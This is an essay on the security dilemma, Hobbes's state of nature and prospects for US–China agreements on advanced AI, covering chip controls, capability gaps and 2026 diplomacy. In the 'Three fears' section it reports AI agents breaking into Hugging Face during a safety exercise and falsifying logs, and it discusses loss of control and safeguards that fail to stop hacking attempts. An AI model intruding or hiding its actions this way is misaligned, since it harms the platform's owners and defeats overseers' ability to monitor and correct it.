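# The security dilemma and international agreements on advanced AI

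## Who is competing over advanced AI, and why states treat it as a security matter

Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. A small number of companies build these systems, and the United States and China both treat them as a source of military and economic power. Each government fears what the other will do with them, which is partly why neither wants to slow down. This is an example of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and their responses leave the first state no safer than before. An agreement to restrain advanced AI is one proposed way out, but rivals who fear each other may be unable to make or keep one, a problem that long predates AI.

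A dispute from 2026 shows the mechanism on a small scale. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

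By August, officials in Beijing had come to see Mythos as a possible offensive weapon, and they asked why Anthropic was denying China access to it for normal purposes. *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (The Business Times) relies on unnamed sources for this, so the details deserve some caution. The suspicion is easy to understand, because a model that finds holes in American banks' software so the banks can fix them will also find holes in Chinese banks' software. Anthropic had also cut off Chinese-controlled companies in 2025 on national security grounds, and argued in its April announcement that the US and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Chinese officials were drawing up responses in case Washington moved against Chinese developers, possibly including sanctions on American AI companies, but were not preparing to act immediately.

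Yet alarm over the same model, Mythos, also led the two governments to talk. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times in May, cited US officials who said that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" take any American proposal to limit a capability for a trap, but in September the two presidents agreed to set up the channel. Within a few months, fear of Mythos had contributed to both threats of sanctions and a diplomatic opening, which raises the question of when fear helps rivals reach an agreement and when it prevents one.

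### Anarchy, and what an agreement can bind

Fear has such a strong influence on relations between states because no authority above them can enforce the promises they make to each other. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy. The term does not mean disorder, since states under anarchy still trade, let each other's airliners through and keep most of their treaties.

A government can give orders to AI companies in its own country and expect them to comply, but no official can do the same to the US or Chinese government. The Business Times reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign entity, and that Anthropic disabled both until it had settled the matter with the administration. The United Nations Security Council can impose obligations on states,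 but the United States and China each hold a veto there.

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. It is usually a treaty, and the basic rule, set down in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is that the parties must perform it in good faith. Whether a document is binding depends on what the governments intended, not on its title, so a "memorandum" can be binding. A binding agreement is not necessarily enforceable. If one party commits a serious breach, the others may suspend or end the treaty, but the International Court of Justice can hear the dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

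A political declaration states what governments intend but does not legally bind them. In November 2024 the United States and China reached a political understanding in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. A government that reversed course on it would lose trust and damage its reputation. The understanding that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also appears to be non-binding.

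Company pledges create no duty to foreign governments. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned from Glasswing, but China would have had no remedy if the report had never appeared. A government can turn a pledge into domestic law, but it can also choose not to. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that only asks some developers to submit powerful models for federal review 30 days before release. Domestic law matters for treaties as well, because a treaty on AI would reach the companies that build the systems only through the laws of the states that signed it.

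A precise declaration that both sides want to keep may restrain them more than a treaty too vague to break, so it would be a mistake to rank these instruments by legal force alone. Legal form still matters because it shows how much the other side has put at stake, which an already suspicious rival will notice.

### The competitors

The historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he argues that the races are connected, and that a slower race between the superpowers would take some pressure off the companies.

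The United States is ahead in advanced AI, and its government intends to keep its lead. Ferguson quotes a White House framework of March 2026 that refers to a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance" and asks Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. At a summit in Shenzhen that November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (Asianet Newsable, *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). He called it superintelligence, a word researchers use for AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. But US officials have used "super intelligence", or SI, simply to mean AI since a September summit where, according to the White House, Trump and President Xi agreed on the term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

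China's aims are less clear. Its official strategy is to spread AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy, and Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see multiple races where Americans see one. But Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, thinks China trails because it lacks computing power rather than by choice. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described a common suspicion in Washington that the talk of applications could be cover for a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Sheehan also pointed to a financial gap, with investors in May 2026 valuing OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion.

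The companies are actors in their own right. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta all aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Their best-known Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The American companies, at least, do not simply act for their government. Anthropic lobbies Washington for tighter limits on China's access to chips, but it also insisted on extra safeguards for military use of its models. Officials responded by banning the federal government from using its technology, and Anthropic is challenging the ban in court.

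Neither superpower can make the best AI chips alone. American firms, above all Nvidia, design them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and South Korean firms supply most of the specialised memory. The governments of these places can therefore influence who is able to build advanced AI, and US export controls depend partly on their cooperation. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains. Asianet Newsable's list of signatories includes Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands.

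Nearly every other state will use advanced AI without building it. Ferguson counts only one real AI company in the European Union, France's Mistral, whose best model ranked 114th on the list he consulted. China is courting states that don't build advanced AI. In a July 2026 speech, Xi offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The offer relies on open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run because their developers publish the trained parameters.

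### How far behind China is

The apparent size of the American lead depends on the test. In spring 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in five fields. In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on hacking alone (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between rival answers.

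| Estimate | What it compares | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models | Hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics | About 8 months behind |
| Epoch AI, data from 2023 | Best Chinese and best US models | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months behind on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, data from January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models of any country | The same index | 4 months behind on average |
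| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best US models at hacking | A simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 on average, against 28.5 |
| Arena, in Axios, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and leading US models | Users' preferences | Ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding |

CAISI converts test scores into a gap in months by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. CAISI fits these values to all the results together, then compares the dates at which American and Chinese models reached a similar ability. A gap of eight months can correspond to a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scores 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1260, which means GPT-5.5 has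 about thirteen times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. Much of the disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI comes from the choice of tests. On one set of contest mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a software test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide to general ability, even though CAISI belongs to one of the two rivals, because it committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on.

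The hacking results show a wider gap. In 41 attempts, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious grade of exploit, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The strongest American models achieved it in 20 of 41 attempts on average. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison and call the findings preliminary.

Together, the estimates suggest that Chinese models trail American ones by roughly four to eight months in general ability, with a large gap in offensive hacking and little or no gap on the everyday work that Arena's users judge. CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models. In April 2026 Anthropic was holding back a model that it rated well above anything it had released, and outsiders cannot know what Chinese laboratories are holding back. Nobody has therefore measured the gap between the two countries' best models, which is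 the gap that matters most to a worried government. American officials also doubt that the lead will last. A White House memo of April 2026 accused Chinese actors, though not Beijing itself, of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks about cooperation.

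### Three fears

One recurring fear is that a rival will dominate. In the strongest version of this fear, the first developer to reach AGI gets a system that improves itself and leaves every competitor behind. Theorists call a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a "winner-takes-all race". A similar fear exists in China. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to take over his own speciality but keeps building it because other companies would carry on without him. He dreads a world in which Anthropic controls the best AI forever. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International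 Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would give no state a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's systems, so even a false belief can start a war.

Even without a hostile rival, a state may fear losing control of an AI system, meaning that the system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. American officials raised this danger with a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024, but the delegation dismissed it as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The danger became more plausible in 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.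 VOA cites the episode as a reason for the planned incident channel. It fell well short of a permanent loss of control, but Bessent has named uncontrollable agents as a possible subject for the US–China talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Miles Brundage argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety, so a state that hurries because it fears being dominated makes an accident more likely for everyone.

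Governments also worry that small groups will gain destructive means that once took the resources of a state, such as biological weapons or the ability to shut down a power grid. Fearon considers this a greater danger than war between the great powers. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away (quoted in Axios, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). Open-weight models add to the problem because a developer cannot recall a model that strangers have already downloaded. When UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to carry out attacks, its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten tries. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result shows only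 that the model can break into small, weakly protected networks once someone has given it a way in. The Chinese government also has reason to worry, although it promotes open models. Chinese officials have discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to reduce the risks of their increasingly powerful systems, and in August 2026 a social-media account with links to the state broadcaster proposed tiering access to future models by how dangerous they are.

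## Hobbes's state of nature, and whether it describes states

In *Leviathan*, published in 1651 at the end of the English Civil War, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of why fear leads to conflict when nobody can enforce promises. He asked how people would live without a common power over them, a condition known as the state of nature, and how they could get out of it. His main concern was civil peace, but he also compared kings with people in that condition, and many scholars of international relations have since read his argument as a description of states. If it does describe them, agreements between states on AI are worth little until somebody can enforce them.

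### How distrust leads to war

Hobbes begins by arguing that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but the differences are too small to make anybody safe, because the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. People of roughly equal ability also have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want. So when two of them want something they cannot both have, neither gives way and they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to come in force and take it, and the invaders then face the same danger from somebody else.

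Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence" and thinks the most reasonable response to it is anticipation. By this he means overpowering as many people as possible, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat.

Hobbes needs to assume only that some people are aggressive. They enjoy conquest and take more than their safety requires. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but if they only defend themselves, the conquerors keep growing until defence fails. Moderate people therefore have to expand as well. They also can't be sure who the conquerors are, so even a few are enough to make everybody suspicious.

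Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence and glory. People fight for gain, for safety and for reputation, and concern for reputation can make them violent over a word or a smile. The result is a war of everyone against everyone, although by "war" Hobbes doesn't necessarily mean fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War lasts as long as people are willing to fight and have no assurance of peace. During that time nobody can count on keeping what they make, so there is little point in farming, building or trading, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

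Hobbes admits that the whole world never lived like this. He points instead to how people behave in civil wars, and to how they lock their doors at night even in a country with laws and armed officers.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied a version of the problem with no conquerors. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he suspects the burglar thinks so.

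Schelling asked whether this spiral could trap two calm, rational people. He gave each player 1 for peace, h for a successful surprise attack, −h for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. He also assumed that each player has some chance, P, of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and that both players know these chances. Suppose h is 0.5 and P is 20% for both. If both try to hold back, each can expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because the expected gains and losses from surprise attacks cancel out. Attacking an opponent who is trying to hold back is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so both hold back. If P is 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack.

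In general, restraint survives as long as P is below 1 − h for both players, and worrying about the other player's worries then adds nothing to the danger. Once P exceeds that limit, the original risk is already enough to start a fight. Hobbes's anticipation is therefore reasonable only when the risk of attack is high or the reward for surprise is large.

The spiral does appear if people become more likely to shoot as they become more frightened. Governments can behave like this without panicking, because their warning systems make mistakes. A government that wants to miss fewer real attacks has to accept more false alarms, such as mistaking a seagull for a bomber. A false alarm may lead it to attack, so when a frightened government makes its warning system more sensitive, it becomes more dangerous to its rival. The rival then has a reason to make its own system more sensitive. Game theorists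 have since modelled how small doubts spread when neither side knows what the other wants.

### Promises, the Fool and the sovereign

Hobbes thought people could escape the state of nature. Fear of death and the hope of a comfortable life incline them towards peace, and they can use reason to work out the terms, which he calls laws of nature. The first is to seek peace as far as they have any hope of getting it, and otherwise to use every advantage of war. The second is to give up their right to do whatever they like, provided that others do so too. Hobbes argues that nobody has a duty to disarm alone, because anyone who did so would make himself prey.

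The third law is that people must keep their covenants, meaning agreements under which at least one side performs later and must be trusted until then. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. Hobbes thinks words are too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger, and writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In the state of nature, therefore, any reasonable suspicion voids a covenant that neither side has yet performed.

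Still, a suspicion excuses a party from keeping a promise only if it comes from something new, because a fear that did not stop the party from promising can't release it from performing. Promises made out of fear are also binding. If a weaker prince accepts a bad peace from a stronger one, he has to keep it until some new and just cause of fear arises. On this view, a country that trailed in AI and signed a treaty under pressure would have to comply, but evidence that its rival was secretly training a forbidden system could release it.

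Hobbes then considers an objection from a character he calls the Fool, who asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes replies that nobody in the state of nature can survive without allies, and that a person who openly says it is reasonable to cheat them can join or remain in an alliance only if the other members make a mistake. He argues that it is foolish to rely on such mistakes to survive, even if the cheat turns out to be lucky.

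E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* takes this passage as evidence that Hobbes saw ample opportunities for cooperation without a sovereign. That seems too strong, since Hobbes's reply covers only cases where one side has already done its part or somebody can enforce the promise. Rivals negotiating their first limits on AI would be in neither situation. But the reply suggests that cooperation can last once one side has taken a first step, as long as the others can detect cheating and the cheater still needs them.

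The Fool's case is strongest when the cheat no longer needs anybody. He imagines a prize so large that the winner can ignore "the power of other men", which is close to what AI theorists mean by a decisive strategic advantage. Hobbes answers, using the example of seizing a throne by rebellion, that nobody can reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, and that success would teach others to try the same. The first point is a judgment about the odds, and a government that believed it was months away from self-improving AI might not accept it. The second has little force against a winner who can stop anyone else from trying.

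Hobbes's solution is a sovereign. Everybody agrees with everybody else to give their power to one person or assembly, which can then punish people enough that they no longer gain by breaking a covenant. He doesn't think alliances are an adequate substitute. When an alliance is small, a small addition to either side can decide the outcome, which encourages an attack, and even a large alliance tends to break up once its common enemy has gone. But if people can't trust each other to keep any agreement, it is hard to see how they could keep the one that creates the sovereign.

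*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, tests Hobbes's solution on software agents. The agents use Q-learning, which means they learn by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. Agents that learn independently often fail to cooperate when defecting is rewarded in the short term. Long placed his agents in a "Civilization Game" modelled on the state of nature, let them take account of how their opponents learn, and let them vote by majority for a sovereign that changed their rewards. He reports that agents with these additions were significantly better than standard ones at finding the cooperative strategy.

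This is a toy model. Long programmed the voting procedure and the sovereign's power into the game, so the agents did not have to solve the hardest parts of creating a sovereign. His result is some evidence that a sovereign helps once it exists, but it doesn't show how governments that distrust each other would create one.

### Where states differ from people

Hobbes himself compared the state of nature to relations between states. He wrote that kings are always in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointing at each other, forts and guns on their frontiers, and spies in neighbouring countries. But he added that because kings protect their subjects' industry in this way, the result is not the misery that individuals suffer without a government. A farmer behind a guarded frontier can still plant a crop and expect to harvest it.

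In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (1981), the international relations scholar Hedley Bull points out that Hobbes never suggests a world government, or even a covenant among sovereigns. Bull thinks this may be consistent with Hobbes's premises, because people form states partly to resist attack from outside, and humanity as a whole has no outside enemy.

Bull also describes two ways states differ from people. First, states are harder to destroy. A person has to sleep, gets ill and grows old, whereas a state can keep up its defences without relying on any one of its members (Bull takes this point from Spinoza). As the military theorist Clausewitz observed, a war is a series of blows with chances to reconsider between them, and a defeated state may recover. Second, some states are much more vulnerable than others, whereas Hobbes's argument depends on everybody being in roughly the same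 danger. Between the world wars, for example, Canada was far safer than Belgium.

It is also less clear what counts as the death of a state. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, notes that for Hobbes a commonwealth exists only while a sovereign effectively represents it. If a conqueror removes the sovereign, the state no longer exists, but most of its people may still be alive and can submit to the conqueror in return for protection. The fear of death, which is central to Hobbes's argument, is therefore weaker when applied to states.

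The philosopher Charles Beitz objects more broadly that the comparison holds only if four things are true: states are the actors in international relations, they have roughly equal power, they can run their internal affairs independently of each other, and they cannot rely on others to keep rules without an enforcer. Beitz thinks all four are false. Companies and other transnational groups influence what governments do, power is very unequal, and one country's prosperity depends on the policies of others. States also keep the rules of postal, health and trade organisations although no world police force makes them. Those that break the rules may face public criticism, embargoes or exclusion from shared benefits.

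In Beitz's argument, inequality also affects whether a state can safely make the first move towards cooperation. If all states are equally vulnerable, none can. But a much stronger state might be able to restrain itself a little without risking its survival, and if so it may have an obligation to try.

These objections show that states do not live in the full misery of Hobbes's state of nature, but they weaken less the narrower claim that distrust drives states to arm. A postal treaty is easy to keep because cheating gains a state little and threatens nobody's survival. Neither is true of a treaty on a technology that might decide wars. Bull accepts that Hobbes's logic still underlies relations between states, even if it becomes fully visible only in a crisis. On his reading of Hobbes, two states that each seek safety through superior power have a real conflict of interest, not just a misunderstanding,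 because they can't both be superior. The same would be true of two governments that each aimed for dominance in AI.

### What advanced AI does to each premise

AI could make Hobbes's first premise, equality, either truer or less true. It becomes truer if small groups can use AI to do damage that once took a government, because the weak could then seriously hurt the strong by what Hobbes calls "secret machination". Open-weight models make this more likely. But if one developer gained a decisive strategic advantage, power would become far less equal than it is now, and that developer's government might be able to dominate every other state. Hobbes's theory allows for this, since he thinks a sovereign can gain power by force as well as by agreement. Bull observes that Hobbes's theory gives people no good reason to resist a world government created by conquest, so long as it protects them. The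 American lead of a few months in public models is not obviously a decisive advantage.

Whether AI makes states easier to destroy is less certain. The question first arose with nuclear weapons, which made possible the single devastating blow that Clausewitz had ruled out. Bull notes that states have not formed a world government in response, and that many people think deterrence has made anarchy safer. No AI system that outsiders have tested comes close to enabling a blow of that size, though a future one might.

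The case is clearest for distrust, which AI makes worse. The rulers Hobbes compared to gladiators could see each other's forts, but a government can't see what a rival laboratory has trained and kept secret. Schelling's reassuring result requires each side to know how likely the other is to attack, which is very hard to estimate when systems are hidden. A belief in decisive advantage makes things worse still by raising h, the value of a successful surprise attack. If h is 0.9, a 10% risk of attack is enough to end restraint. If h is above 1, so that winning is better than peace, both sides attack whatever the risk. AI might also help by improving warning systems, but a system that failed in unfamiliar conditions would produce the false alarms that Schelling worried about.

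AI weakens the link between distrust and violence, however, because a frightened state can build faster instead of attacking. Building faster doesn't destroy the rival, so both sides, unlike the householder and the burglar, have time to find out that they were wrong. Racing has its own dangers, and a state that expected to lose the race permanently might consider a preventive attack. But a mistaken decision to speed up is usually easier to reverse than a mistaken attack.

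Competition for gain depends on what the competitors want. The "winner-takes-all race" that many in Washington see would satisfy Hobbes's premise, since two countries can't both be the dominant power. A contest over who uses AI best in industry mostly would not, because one country's use of AI to develop medicines or run factories need not prevent another's. Glory is harder to separate from other motives, as a government that boasts about its lead may want prestige, deterrence or both.

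Hobbes's doubts about cooperation without a sovereign still apply to governments, though not to companies in the same country. States are especially interdependent in AI because neither the United States nor China can make the best chips alone, which should give each state a reason to stay on good terms with the others. For now, though, the United States uses the supply chain mainly to hold China back, which gives China another reason for distrust.

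AI could even become the outside enemy that humanity has lacked. A system that escaped everyone's control would threaten both the United States and China, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were a mild example of that danger. But the two countries would unite against it only if both considered it serious, and Hobbes would expect their alliance to break up once the danger had passed.

### A world authority, or agreements without one

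If Hobbes is right that only a common power can secure peace, the direct solution for AI is a world authority that could compel the United States and China to obey. Neither shows any sign of accepting one, and President Trump has rejected even "globalist regulation". Like Hobbes's subjects, they would also have to hand over their power to the sovereign and keep very little with which to resist it. An authority strong enough to stop a superpower from training a forbidden system would probably need very capable AI of its own, and states that fear a rival's decisive advantage would have similar reasons to fear the authority's advantage.

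Bull argues that even if states agreed to disarm completely, they would keep enough force to maintain order at home, and those forces would then matter in relations between states. The problem is worse for AI, because a country that gave up military AI would still want powerful systems for its economy, and some of them would have military uses.

The alternative is to reach agreements that reduce distrust without a world authority. The nuclear superpowers did some of this from the 1950s on. Bull describes how they improvised what Hobbes called "articles of peace", including arms control and ways to manage crises, while continuing to deter each other. Under Hobbes's rules, new and reasonable suspicions can void a covenant, so the parties need a way to settle suspicions before they act on them. He also thinks nobody is fit to judge his own case, so a party's own assurance should not be the only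 evidence that it has complied.

Schelling also suggests that a state can gain by making its rival safer. He imagines two business partners who don't quite trust each other and so keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. Similarly, a state may benefit from improving its rival's warning system or visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise.

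Chinese access to Mythos was disputed. Access to the model would have given China a possible weapon, but repairs for the flaws in its banks and power grids might have made both China and the United States safer. But a repair can reveal the flaw it fixes, so the United States would have had to protect its own systems first.

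## The security dilemma: how defensive steps look like threats

In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), the political scientist John Herz argued that fear is enough to make moderate people take up arms, whereas Hobbes's explanation required at least a few conquerors. According to Herz, groups under anarchy gather power only to protect themselves, but none of them can ever feel entirely secure, so they keep accumulating more. He called this a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

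The British historian Herbert Butterfield described nearly the same predicament in *History and Human Relations* (1951). Herz traced it to anarchy, but Butterfield blamed human nature, including the difficulty of feeling somebody else's fear. A government knows that its own intentions are harmless and can't see why its rival doesn't know this too. Unlike Herz, Butterfield thought this predicament lay behind every war. *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008) points out that he also saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming their mutual suspicion.

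The most familiar definition of the security dilemma comes from the American political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that many of a state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) notes that people protecting their homes can usually avoid this problem, since bars on the windows alarm only burglars. But Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and the same ships could raid any other country's coast. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would let Germany conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He was right, but he overlooked Germany's colonies and overseas trade, which the British navy could seize in any quarrel.

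In 2009, Shiping Tang, a Chinese scholar of international relations, proposed a stricter definition of the security dilemma. It requires anarchy, some build-up of power, and an absence of malign intentions on both sides. Herz and Jervis mostly had states without malign intentions in mind, but Tang made this a condition, so if either side means to do harm, the situation is not a security dilemma. His definition is cleaner but harder to apply, because a government can't tell whether it is in a security dilemma without knowing its rival's intentions, and its uncertainty about them is central to the problem.

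A security dilemma differs from a plain conflict of interests. Two governments that claim the same island would still disagree if they knew each other's intentions, whereas two states in Tang's security dilemma could then stop competing. The term also excludes greedy states, which want to expand for reasons other than safety. Arms races overlap with security dilemmas, but two greedy states can race without misunderstanding each other, and a state can alarm its neighbours without building weapons. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) includes new alliances among the steps that cause such alarm, and Jervis adds buffer zones. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he found some new territory that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that these gateways kept getting further from India.

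### How the spiral works

A British army memo of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how a spiral starts. Britain was considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and did not know whether Russia would build one. The memo's author, W. G. Nicholson, reasoned that Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built. If both built, the two lines would cancel each other out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. On balance, he favoured building. He classed a British railway as a defensive advantage and a Russian one as an offensive advantage, and he never considered that neither country might build.

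A Russian official who learned of the British line could have reasoned the same way. He could see track advancing towards territory that Russia cared about, but he could not see Nicholson's motives, so the safe response was to build too. Russian construction would then have looked in London like proof that Russia had been planning an advance all along. The British could not have known that their own precaution had caused the construction, and they would have had a reason to take another precaution.

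Jervis attributes the spiral partly to failures of empathy. Leaders don't see that their own arms frighten others, so they don't see that others may be arming out of fear. His example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with him that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear it. By that reasoning, a Soviet protest could only be evidence that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

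Leaders who think this way will also overestimate how much safer more weapons will make them. If more weapons cost only money, adding some seems prudent whenever there is doubt. Two states that both want to keep things as they are can end up in a much worse conflict than their actual interests require.

### Two models with opposite advice

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted this spiral model with the deterrence model. In the deterrence model, wars start because an aggressor thinks its opponents are weak or irresolute. Concessions lead it to ask for more, so the right policy is to arm and stand firm. In the spiral model, the other side is frightened, and arming frightens it further, so the right policy is to reassure it.

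Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, applies the distinction to current American policy. The standard advice for dealing with a greedy China would be to strengthen America's military advantages, make its resolve clear and weaken China economically. If China is mainly insecure, the same measures could make it more dangerous.

Leaders can mistake a defensive state for an aggressor, or an aggressor for a state with limited aims. Jervis thinks British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only fair treatment, but with Hitler in power it helped destroy Europe.

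Some evidence suggests that people's first instinct is deterrence. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that intuition favours retaliation and standing firm, while careful thought tends towards diplomacy. They found support in a time-pressure experiment, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American Cold War officials and a case study of Ronald Reagan. Deterrence may still be the right policy towards a particular rival, but the findings suggest that a hurried government will tend to choose it whether or not the rival is greedy. This matters if officials believe they are months from losing a race.

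### Chip controls and the San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a supply-chain pact, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), the Commerce Department released a rule the same day to stop companies headquartered in China from accessing advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries. Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen four days later.

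Washington describes all this as protection. The Declaration's signatories (full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026) affirm that no nation can be secure without securing its critical systems and technologies. They describe a shared effort to protect technologies that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage, as well as the ports, energy systems and data networks that AI supply chains rely on. They don't mention China. The Declaration came out of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains. When the coalition began in December 2025, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA.

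Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, explained the fear behind it in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, warning that opponents were turning supply chains into weapons and using dependency "as a leash". China has in fact restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics manufacturers need. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* reports that the Trump administration considers China's later easing of those limits insufficient.

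The same measures look threatening to Beijing. *China's blueprint for global AI governance*, published in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, presents Pax Silica as part of a pattern of exclusive blocs, abused export controls and restricted investment, which it says are widely seen as attempts to hold back China and the developing world. When reporters asked about the Declaration, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "forming exclusive groupings". The group may soon grow. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. Dutch membership would matter a great deal to China because its chipmakers cannot replace the machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

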